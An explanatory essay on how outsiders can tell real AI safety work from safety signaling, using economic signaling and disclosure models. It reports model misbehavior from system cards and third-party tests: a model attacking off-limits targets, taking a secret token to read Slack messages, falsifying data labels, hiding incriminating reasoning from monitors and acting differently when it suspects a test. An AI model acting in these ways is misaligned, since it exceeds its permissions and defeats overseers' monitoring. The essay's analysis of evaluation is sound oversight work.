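# Telling substantive safety work from symbolic safety signaling in AI releases

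## Why outsiders cannot easily tell real safety work from its appearance

Companies that build large AI models make claims about safety each time they release one. Some of these claims rest on substantive safety work, which lowers or measures the risk from an AI system. Others amount to symbolic safety signaling, which consists of statements, documents or labels that make a developer look safe whether or not the risk has changed. Critics use the word safetywashing for presenting something as a safety advance when it does little or nothing for safety in particular. The two can look much the same from outside a company, for reasons that economists and sociologists worked out in the 1970s in research unrelated to AI.

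### What a release shows its readers

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that writes software and operates computers on a user's behalf. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means roughly that the model does what its developers and users intend. The page reported a safety score alongside capability scores, such as 98% on a very hard mathematics test. The safety score came from a test OpenAI had built to measure whether a model stuck on a difficult or impossible task would attack targets it had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time with its production safeguards off, while Astra did so 0% of the time.

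A safety score of this sort counts how often a model did the wrong thing in situations the developer set up. To learn what the situations were, a reader has to open the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises, with a second copy of the answer planted in neighboring infrastructure that was off limits. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked this decoy in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions in the card that a zero on two planted services, under unusual conditions, is limited evidence about other tasks. It expanded its discussion of such limits on September 9, six days after the launch.

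The launch also involved OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore requires OpenAI to keep safeguards on Astra even inside the company. Some developers also write a risk report, in which they argue, with evidence, that the risk from their models is at a stated level.

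Third-party evaluation means testing or review by an organization other than the developer. Astra's outside testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which simulated hard hacking challenges where someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by offering malicious code to uninvolved open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. So a model with a perfect score for staying within bounds on one test went out of bounds in 12% of runs on another. It is unclear how much can be concluded from the 12% figure, because Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and the institute was still studying whether this suspicion affected its actions.

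A reader in a hurry can turn to OpenAI's one-page *Safety overview* (2026), which makes seven points. One is the unwelcome finding that Astra is better than Sol at keeping incriminating material out of the written reasoning that monitors read. The overview leaves out the institute's result.

OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 with its own card. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that card, Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI with stating plainly that this was its first public model to reach the framework's "High" level for AI self-improvement. He was much less impressed by the alignment scores, which had stayed about the same while the model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested.

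### Safety as a credence good

A shopper can judge a shirt before buying it and a restaurant meal after eating it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni, described products whose quality the buyer may not learn even after using them. Economists now call these credence goods, after the paper's term "credence qualities". One of the paper's examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, so the surgeon, who does know, can sell an unnecessary operation.

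Much of AI safety is like the appendix. Before the launch OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with both models, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior, the kind a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra drew 34 such flags and Sol 73. Suppose a customer gives each model 500 similar tasks, and treat the flags as independent events. The chance of getting through without a single serious incident is

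- with Astra, (1 − 34/54,218)^500, or about 73%;
- with Sol, (1 − 73/54,218)^500, or about 51%.

A clean record is the most likely outcome with either model, so it gives the customer very little evidence about which one misbehaves twice as often. The customer may also not notice misbehavior when it happens. In one of the flagged runs, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Someone who checked only whether the duplicates had stopped would have been satisfied with the result.

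Regulators and the public are mostly in a worse position to judge than customers. They have no history of using the model for everyday tasks, and the harms that worry them most, such as a large cyberattack or help with a dangerous pathogen, would fall largely on people who never used it. Those harms are also rare, or have not happened yet, so there is no accident record like the one for cars.

Expertise helps outsiders less than one might hope. Mowshowitz (2026), who has read many of the cards companies publish with their models, discussed the one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agreed that the model had not crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk, but he wanted to know what number would have crossed it. Anthropic's graders had estimated that reproducing the test teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an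 earlier model. He complained that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes an ultimately intuitive call. He thought the calls were usually good, but he objected to the one on the automation of AI research. Another expert could disagree with him about either biological risk or AI research and would have no stated cutoff to appeal to.

Unlike Darby and Karni's surgeon, who knows whether the appendix was diseased, an AI developer may not know whether its model is safe. But it knows much more than anyone else about how hard it tried, which tests it ran and which results it left out.

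### Symbolic action and the two kinds of decoupling

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them. An office with the right name or a written policy gives an organization legitimacy whether or not it affects the daily work. Following the policy strictly might get in the way of that work, so organizations let what they do differ from what the policy says, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

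Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization has a rule but does not follow it. In means-ends decoupling, the organization follows the rule, but doing so does not produce the intended result.

The plainest gap between policy and practice in AI is a pledge that a company does nothing to carry out. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives the example of a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge but has "no policy, board, or audits". The paper is mainly about AI washing, in which firms exaggerate how much AI they use or how well it works. Elsayed argues that AI washing, like greenwashing, exploits the difficulty outsiders have in verifying claims. The Astra card describes a milder, real case. OpenAI set new safeguards for internal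 work with the model, and it reports that it paused workloads that did not comply until they did. For a time, then, some internal work did not follow the new rules, and the public knows this only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

A gap between means and ends is harder to see, even from inside. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about two hundred times lower than Sol's 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness, meaning it recognized that it was probably being tested, in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing window, the low rates of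 misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

OpenAI and Apollo both did their part: OpenAI provided the model, Apollo tested it, and OpenAI published Apollo's caveat. Even so, the tests could not establish what a reader would naturally take them to establish. If OpenAI had published the two percentages without the caveat, few outsiders could have guessed that the tests had this limit.

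Outside testing can also change the model, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows. SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, received access on October 26. One of its tests asks a model to help get dangerous sequences past DNA order screening. With OpenAI's separate biology filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of these requests, while previous models had refused all of them. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request with the filters still off. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users may never have been able to exploit the weakness. It still mattered because a determined user might get around the filters, and because OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers.

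That is substantive work, although the repair has been shown to work only on the benchmark that exposed the fault. SecureBio published its account on December 2, fifteen days after the release. On release day, readers cannot tell whether "external testing" means work like this or three days of inconclusive testing.

Bromley and Powell's distinction also separates symbolic action from bad faith. A company that ignores its own policy usually knows it, but one that faithfully runs a test with no bearing on the danger may fully believe in the test, as may the people who run it. Looking for signs of insincerity will therefore catch some companies that ignore their policies but miss nearly all of those that run irrelevant tests.

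### Where the word "safetywashing" comes from

Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in the 1980s when writing about hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and saved money on laundry. Economists have since given the word a narrower meaning, which concerns a company's choice of which true facts to publish. "Ethics washing" came into use in the late 2010s, as companies and governments issued many sets of AI principles. In 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the term to the European Union's AI guidelines, which he had helped to write.

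At least one person who worked in AI ethics remembers hearing "safety-washing" in 2018. The word caught on among alignment researchers after Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed it as a name for something he thought had already begun. He argued that as the alignment field attracts more money and attention, more people have reason to present their projects as friendlier to alignment than they are. His example was a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He did not assume bad motives in the similar case of greenwashing, where he guessed that hotels' environmental signs do slight good on balance and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care.

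The replies to Scholl included a proposal for the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire in which researchers who say that a paper reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe must explain how. One critic compared it to the safety forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, and feared that it would push researchers with nothing to say about safety to say something. The critic also said that almost any AI paper helps with safety if described abstractly enough. A defender answered that researchers would make the claim anyway, in conversation and to funders, and that writing it down at least gives opponents something specific to criticize. Both can be right, since a form makes a bad argument easier to find but doesn't ensure that anyone checks it.

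Early in 2023 a post written for the Effective Altruism Forum set out what a company might do if it wanted to overstate its concern for safety. It could

- pick whichever approach to safety is most convenient and concentrate on that;
- say "safety" and mean other things the public wants from AI, such as freedom from bias or hateful language;
- start a safety team, feature it in the media and give it little power;
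- promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy.

According to the post, this does harm even when each item does a little good. It leads people to work for or fund a company on a false impression, and a company that can win approval with the safety label has less reason to pay for safety work.

The second tactic drew an objection from a commenter, who wrote that anyone can measure a firm's carbon emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the term "safety-washing" could be used to attack anyone who favors a different approach. Making today's models unbiased and civil makes AI safer, and a researcher who expects serious harm from AI but finds the arguments for human extinction flimsy may honestly call such work safety. The post's author agreed that the term could be misused this way but still applied it to a company that finds the harder problem too hard, works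 on an easier one, and lets the public assume it has dealt with both.

The commenter is right about the word, because work that protects people from a present harm lowers a risk from an AI system and is therefore substantive. The author's remaining complaint, that evidence about one risk is offered as reassurance about another, still stands. Researchers have since used the term in a more technical sense. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ask whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. Readers of release documents can usefully ask which risk a claim is about. For example, OpenAI's seven points on Astra include better protection for users under 18. If the improvement is real, it matters a good deal to those users and their parents, but it has no bearing on whether the model will attack someone else's server.

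## What makes a claim costly to fake

An outsider who cannot inspect a company's safety work can still consider how hard the company's claim would be to fake. If a company that hadn't done the work could make the same claim about as easily as one that had, the claim is weak evidence, however much money went into it.

### When a signal separates two kinds of company

The economist Michael Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. In his example, a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able worker is worth 2. Anyone in it can get an education, which doesn't make them more able. But y units of education cost a less able worker y in money and effort, and an able worker only y/2. Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least y* units is able, and pays those workers 2 and everyone else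 1.

Each worker will then choose either no education or exactly y*, since any other amount costs more without raising the wage. A less able worker chooses none if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1. An able worker chooses y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2. So any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly and makes the employer's initial guess correct.

The same reasoning works for a company that wants people to believe it does substantive safety work. Let B be what their belief is worth to the company. Let c_S be the cost of the signal to a company with the substance, and c_H the cost to a hollow company that lacks it. The signal separates the two if

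c_S < B < c_H.

When B exceeds both costs, both companies send the signal. When B is below both, neither does. Readers learn nothing in either case.

In a hypothetical example, a company gains $50 million in extra sales if people believe its safety claims. It can support them with a long system card or with a review by an outsider who is free to publish bad findings. The card costs slightly more for a company whose safety work is symbolic, because its staff have to write around the gaps. The review costs any company $5 million in fees and staff time. A bad finding would leave the company $100 million worse off than a clean report, and the chance of a bad finding is 10% if its safety work is substantive and 80% if it is symbolic.

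| Signal | Cost with the substance | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Long system card | $8 million | $9 million |
| Outside review, free to publish | 5 + 10% × 100 = $15 million | 5 + 80% × 100 = $85 million |

Both companies publish the card, because $8 million and $9 million are both well below $50 million. Making the card twice as long would double the expense, and both would still publish it. Only the company with substantive safety work orders the review, although the review's up-front price is lower than the card's. The difference between the companies' choices comes entirely from the risk of a bad finding. If the companies could veto publication, the review would cost each of them $5 million, and both would order one.

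Spence also found stable outcomes in which every applicant gets the education because those without it would earn less, so the employer learns nothing from it. He described such education requirements as "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". Publishing a system card may now be a prerequisite of this kind, though the card's contents can still be informative.

### What talk can convey when it is free

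Publishing a blog post that calls a model safe costs a company almost nothing, whether or not it has done careful safety work. Economists call such a statement cheap talk if nobody can check it either. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can still convey information if the better-informed sender's interests are close enough to the receiver's. But the information will be coarse, because the sender in effect divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reports only which one contains the truth.

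Suppose a model's true safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the company wants the public to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. Exact reports would not stay honest, because the company would add 0.1 to each and the public would learn to subtract it. But the company can honestly report whether safety is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). The public's best guesses are then 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A company whose model is at 0.3 would like the public to think 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses. Below 0.3 the company prefers to say "low" and above it "high", so both messages are honest. However, a model at 0.35 gets the same label as a model at 1. If the company wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the public can't trust even these two labels.

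According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, messages that are free to send can reveal everything if the two sides want the same thing, and reveal nothing if one side's gain is the other's loss. A developer and its customers are somewhere between these extremes. Neither wants the model to delete the customer's files, so a warning against using an early version for important work is believable. A general assurance of safety at launch is much less believable, because the developer wants people to believe it whether or not it is true.

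### Checking, and the price of being caught

A statement that costs nothing to make can still be credible if somebody may check it later. Let G be the gain from a lie, p the chance that someone detects it and F the penalty that follows. For a company that cares only about its average return, lying doesn't pay if

p × F > G.

Suppose a company gains $50 million from a false safety claim and faces a $200 million penalty if caught, counting lost customers and staff as well as fines. The chance of detection has to exceed 25% for the lie to lose money on average. If the chance is only 5%, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion. A larger penalty can make up for less checking only within limits, because a company can't lose more than it has and no penalty deters a lie that nobody could detect.

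This is closely related to Spence's condition. In the invented review, $80 million of the hollow company's $85 million cost is the expected loss from exposure, an 80% chance of losing $100 million. An honest company that makes a checkable statement may pay nothing, so c_S can be zero while c_H is large. Biologists have come to a similar view of animal signals. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) report in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* that the potential cost of cheating keeps signals honest. Later models, they report, contradicted an older theory, the Handicap Principle, which held that an honest signal must be costly to produce.

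Most statements in a release fall between claims that nobody can check and facts that anyone can check. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the two ends of a continuum. At the checkable end, a developer can't lie but can still leave things out, which is a separate problem.

Spence left reputation out of his model because job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers release models several times a year, so someone who catches a false claim in one release can discount the developer's claims in the next. This doesn't help with false claims that can't be detected.

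### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists face a similar problem with governments, which have reason to bluff about whether they will go to war. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorts the costs of a signal by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does next. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies Quek's four mechanisms to AI.

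- Tied-hands costs arise later, and only if the sender breaks its word. A developer that publicly promises to test every model before release will look bad if it skips one.
- Sunk costs are gone from the start, whatever the sender does next. CSET's examples include large investments in facilities for testing AI.
- Installment costs come due over time whether or not the sender keeps its word. Filters that screen a model's conversations for dangerous uses add to the cost of every answer. An estimate in *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* put the addition for Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4 at probably around 4%, though plausibly more like 10%.
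- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can recover some of them by following through. CSET lists investment in more interpretable models, meaning models whose inner workings people can understand. A company that uses the results to find faults gets something back for its money, and one that wanted only the announcement does not.

Two of these kinds of cost are by definition lower for an honest sender. A sender incurs tied-hands costs only if it breaks its word, and recovers reducible costs only if it keeps it. A testing facility costs an insincere company as much as a careful one, so it distinguishes them only if they differ in some other way, such as how much they value the facility. Installment costs also have what Quek calls a commitment problem, because the sender may stop incurring them. A developer could loosen its filters a year after launch, so a promise to keep them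 may need a tied-hands cost to back it up.

Quek tested how people react to each kind in four experiments with 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online in December 2017. Every participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. He assigned each of them at random to one kind of cost and one level, either 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

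| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost helped only when it was reducible. For the other three kinds of cost, the low-cost threat scored slightly below the free one, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Quek takes this as support for an older conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve.

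He concludes that all four kinds can improve credibility when the cost is high. The evidence for installments is thin. Ratings were higher at high cost than at low cost (p = 0.040), but their lead over ratings at no cost could easily be chance (p = 0.147). Comparisons between the rows are also risky, because the ratings at zero cost range from 3.11 to 4.45 even though X incurred no cost in any of those conditions. The wording alone therefore changed ratings by more than a high sunk cost did.

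The experiments measured what people believe, which can differ from what they ought to believe. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a costless threat found it credible. If people read company announcements the same way, a developer can get some of the benefit of a costly signal from cheap talk.

### A system card and a delay

In one of its case studies, CSET compared two signals from AI companies. OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4 model in March 2023. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product.

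The study found that researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks responded well to the card, but that it did less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety. OpenAI's other actions overshadowed it, above all the launch of ChatGPT four months before. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview" and built it on a model that was already in wide use, which is presumably why it published no comparable safety testing. Competitors hurried to catch up, and Google created a faster process for its internal reviews. This looked much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

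CSET judged that Anthropic's delay made its commitment to safety more credible because the company gave up possible revenue it could not recover later. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost.

The judgment is reasonable, but it depends on facts that outsiders could not easily check. Delaying a release costs a company money only if the product is ready, so the strength of the signal depends on the evidence that Claude was ready. The delay may also have done little to slow the race. One commenter on an online forum gave about a 30% chance that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and that this had helped prompt the development of ChatGPT. Even if that is true, Anthropic still made a real sacrifice, which is some evidence of its intentions.

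Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was on OpenAI's board at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told her the study had harmed the company. He evidently thought it mattered how experts read such signals.

### Rich companies, wasted money and honest mistakes

Companies differ in how easily they can produce whatever outsiders reward, as well as in whether they have the substance. Spence's condition assumes only the second difference. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models senders who vary both in how they would act if nobody were judging them and in "gaming ability", which is how easily they can improve on that behavior when they are judged. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural behavior. A thick system card may then show mainly that a company can afford a large evaluation staff. The model also implies a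 drawback to transparency, because showing the same actions to additional observers can make them less informative for those already watching. A company that writes a card for a few hundred researchers might make it less candid once investors and regulators start to read it.

A signal that used to work can also fail when the stakes rise. If B in the invented example goes from $50 million to $100 million, the hollow company will order the outside review too, since its expected cost is only $85 million. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss an extreme version, in which the United States tries to assure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The gains from breaking that promise could be so large that an aggressive government would do almost anything to look restrained until it had the power to act. They add that a government's intentions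 can change after it has sent an honest signal, because new people take charge or the same people change their minds. Companies also get new managers and investors. For such cases, Patell and Guest also consider steps that would make the promise difficult or impossible to break.

Signaling also wastes resources. In Spence's example, raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 makes the able workers spend more on education without improving the sorting. If the two groups are equally large, everyone would be better off with no signaling and a wage of 1.5 for all. In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) calculate that a winner-take-all signaling contest with N candidates wastes exactly (N − 1)/N of the surplus. If five developers competed this way for one government contract, signaling would use up four fifths of the surplus.

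Safety signals need not be this wasteful, because some also reduce risk. SecureBio's testing, for example, led OpenAI to fix a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. But a measure can be useful without being a good signal. Spence notes that if education is productive enough relative to its cost, everyone will get a lot of it and it may no longer distinguish them. Likewise, a safeguard that is worth its cost because it prevents embarrassing failures will appeal even to a company that doesn't care about safety. It still protects people, but it's poor evidence of the company's motives.

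The most serious limitation, at least for AI, is that a signal of good intent does not show that the work succeeded. Suppose a third company in the invented example has done its safety work badly without realizing it. It thinks the reviewer has a 10% chance of finding something serious, when the true chance is 80%. It therefore expects the review to cost $15 million and orders one, just as the company with substantive safety work does. Outsiders can't tell these two companies apart by their decision to invite a reviewer, but they often can from the reviewer's findings, so what a check found deserves more weight than a company's willingness to be checked. The findings still depend on the quality of the test. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra, for example, were inconclusive.

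### Reading what companies do anyway

Observers learned something about OpenAI's priorities from the ChatGPT launch, although OpenAI hadn't intended it as a statement about safety. Rosenstock (2023) generalizes from cases like this in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*. Any visible output or action can serve as a signal, including what a company does not say or do, and companies can't choose which signals outsiders find informative. She argues that declarations of ethical commitment can work as signals only if they reliably accompany ethical behavior, which depends on the surrounding incentives.

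She therefore asks whether outsiders should look for natural by-products of AI development or design new signals. By-products take less work to establish, but they greatly limit what outsiders can learn about. The release schedule is one possible by-product to use. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before the launch, while Apollo had three days with a near-final version of its predecessor. To give outsiders more time with a model before launch, a developer has to delay the launch or finish the model sooner, and a company in a hurry won't want to do either.

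By-products can also mislead. A short testing period may mean that the company was careless, or that the testers already had tools from the previous model. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments, or from companies in other countries. Once outsiders begin to reward a by-product, it also becomes worth faking. If readers start counting days of access, a developer can hand over an unfinished version early and advertise the long testing period. Rosenstock lists this kind of gaming among the problems her approach has to solve.

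Her approach also avoids having to guess at motives, since a signal can mislead without anyone intending it to.

### Three questions for any safety claim

Whether a claim takes the form of a pledge, a test score or a launch date, a reader can ask:

1. What would this cost a company without the substance?
2. Who can check it?
3. What is lost if it is false?

OpenAI reported 34 flags for serious misbehavior from replaying its staff's past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. A company that had never run such a replay could publish the same number with almost no effort. The people best placed to contradict OpenAI's figure are employees who can see the records. If it were false, the consequences for OpenAI would depend on whether one of them spoke up and how customers, courts and regulators responded.

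## How true statements can mislead: selective disclosure

A company can mislead people about safety without publishing anything false. If it runs ten tests and does well on three, it can report only those three, and every number in the report will be correct. Publishing favorable facts while withholding unfavorable ones is called selective disclosure. Whether it misleads readers depends on what they infer from the missing results.

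### Why hiding a bad result should not work

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that under certain conditions a company gains nothing by hiding facts. Suppose many companies each have a safety score, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A company can publish its score or withhold it, but can't fake it. If they all kept quiet, outsiders would guess 50 for each, so every company above 50 would want to publish. Outsiders would then lower their guess for the silent ones to 25. Companies between 25 and 50 would then do better by publishing, which would lower the guess to 12.5. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a company with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

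The argument assumes that outsiders can verify what a company publishes, that publishing doesn't hurt the company, and that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. If publishing hurts a company as much as losing 10 points would, unraveling stops early. Companies below 20 stay silent, outsiders guess 10 for them, and a company at exactly 20 does equally well either way. An AI developer can have a legitimate reason of this kind to stay silent, because the details of a weakness may help an attacker. Real readers may also be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires, as many were in Quek's experiments.

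### When outsiders cannot tell what a company knows

Unraveling also assumes that the company has the information and that everyone knows it does. A company that says nothing about a test may have failed it or never run it.

Let r be the probability that a model would do well on some test, and θ the probability that the company has run the test and knows the result. The company publishes good results and withholds bad ones. It is therefore silent unless it has a good result, which makes the probability of silence 1 − rθ. The probability that it is silent and the model would do well is r(1 − θ), because this happens only if it hasn't run the test. After silence, then, the chance that the truth is good is

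r(1 − θ) / (1 − rθ).

With r = 0.6, a hundred companies would on average divide up like this:

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, good result, published | 30 | 54 |
| Tested, bad result, silent | 20 | 36 |
| Not tested, would have done well, silent | 30 | 6 |
| Not tested, would have done badly, silent | 20 | 4 |
| Share of silent companies that are good | 30/70 = 0.43 | 6/46 = 0.13 |

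When only half the companies test, outsiders give a company that is hiding a failure a 43% chance of being good. They give the same 43% to companies that didn't test, which would otherwise get 60%. When nine in ten test, silence looks much worse, and when every company tests (θ = 1), it proves failure.

If a company publishes a list of the tests it ran, readers know it has a result for each one (θ = 1). If a system card names a test but gives no result, readers can reasonably assume the result was bad, unless the company has another good reason to withhold it. A visible redaction in an outside review similarly shows that a passage was withheld. But a company can leave a failed test off its list, so the list is more informative if the company publishes it before it has the results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

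The formula can also be used to calculate how much a company gains from being able to claim it never looked. Suppose its reward is proportional to the probability that outsiders give its model of being good, and θ = 0.5. If the company doesn't test, it gets 0.43. If it tests in public, it gets 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.60. If it tests in private, it gets 1 with probability 0.6 and can still get 0.43 otherwise by withholding the bad result, for an average of 0.77. The company therefore does best by testing while outsiders think it may not have. "We haven't tested for that" is a weaker excuse when a large developer says it about an obvious danger than when a small developer does.

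### What happens when critics punish half-truths

Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell (2011) built the first economic model of selective disclosure in environmental claims. Their paper, *Greenwash*, defines greenwashing as selective disclosure that makes a company's environmental or social performance look better than it is. One of their examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which advertised its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed the system on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. Critics can try to penalize companies for selective disclosure.

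In their model, a company has two activities. Each succeeds with probability r, and outsiders know r. For each activity, there is a probability θ that the company learns the outcome in time to report it. The company can withhold an outcome but can't lie about it. If it reports one success and nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. If the activist finds that the company hid a failure it knew about, the company incurs a penalty. This is the deterrence condition from the last section, applied to an omission instead of a lie.

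The penalty matters only to a company that knows of one success and one failure. Any other company can publish whatever successes it has and keep quiet about failures without risking the penalty. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the company with the mixed record gets 1 by publishing both outcomes. If it publishes only the success, with r = 0.6 and θ = 0.5, outsiders value the missing activity at 0.43, as in the earlier example. The company then gets 1.43, so without a penalty every company in this position greenwashes.

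A small expected penalty changes the behavior of companies at the two extremes. If it is 0.2 and θ is 0.5, Lyon and Maxwell's formulas give these results for a company with a mixed record:

- If r is below 0.2, it publishes both outcomes. Outsiders already expect failures, so hiding one gains it little.
- If r is between about 0.33 and 0.89, it greenwashes.
- If r is above about 0.95, it publishes nothing. Outsiders already expect successes, so announcing one isn't worth the risk.

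In the gaps between these ranges, companies choose at random between the neighboring strategies.

Once the expected penalty reaches 1, which is the most that greenwashing could ever gain, nobody greenwashes. A company with a mixed record then publishes both outcomes if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and nothing if r is above it. Publishing both is still worth 1, so the choice depends on whether silence is worth more:

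| Chance of success (r) | Chance of knowing (θ) | Value of silence | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.86 | Both outcomes |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.27 | Nothing |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.57 | Both outcomes |

The company in the second row is fairly good but often doesn't know its own results. It published its success before there was a penalty but now publishes nothing, so the public knows less about it. Lyon and Maxwell call such companies "uninformed greens". They advise activists who want more disclosure to concentrate on companies that probably have poor records and know it, because those companies respond to pressure by publishing more.

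At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, campaigners gave BP a mock award for its "Beyond Petroleum" advertising. They focused less on Exxon, which had been among the loudest skeptics about climate change. An oil company watching this could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to mention the climate.

The third row shows what Lyon and Maxwell expect from an environmental management system, a company's procedures for tracking its effects on the environment. They assume that the system only raises θ, without making the company any cleaner. Because outsiders know that θ is higher, they stop accepting ignorance as an explanation for silence. As θ approaches 1, a company with a mixed record discloses everything. A standing program of safety tests could have the same effect on an AI developer, provided that outsiders know which tests it includes.

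In the model, no company has a reason to adopt such a system. A company's average value is the same with or without one, and a company that discovers a failure will wish it could still plead ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study finding that many American firms declined to adopt ISO 14001, a standard for these systems, to limit public access to internal information. They leave out the benefits of better control over a company's operations, which might be enough to persuade it to adopt one. But their result supports requiring companies to keep track of their failures, even if the record-keeping does nothing else.

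In the model, everyone eventually learns which activities failed, but not which failures the company knew about when it made its report. So critics can't punish an omission just by waiting; somebody has to find out what the company knew at the time. For an AI developer, this would mean keeping dated records of its tests, including the ones it chose not to publish. A company that never ran a test can't be caught this way, because it has no result to hide.

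### Which facts companies publish about pollution

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. Lyon and Maxwell interpret this as a response to closer scrutiny, which fits their model, but a longer environmental section can consist entirely of good news.

A better measure would compare what a company publishes with what it leaves out. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, attempted this for 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, using data from 2004 to 2007. (Yanhua Zhou was a third author of the 2016 published version.) They bought estimates of each company's pollution and resource use from Trucost, a research firm, which also put a price on the resulting damage. Their measure was the share of relevant indicators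 a company published minus the share of its total damage those indicators covered.

In one illustration, a railroad publishes figures for 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81%, which makes it look very open. But those 22 account for only 51% of the damage. The railroad scores 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30, and a positive score means it has disclosed mainly the less harmful items.

Marquis and Toffel found that worse polluters disclosed less selectively, even though they had more to hide. In the working-paper version, a company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse scored about 0.1 lower on selective disclosure, or 0.44 of a standard deviation. The difference was larger in countries with more environmental groups per person and in countries with stronger civil liberties. Marquis and Toffel had predicted that both factors would also affect companies in general, but they detected no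 such effect.

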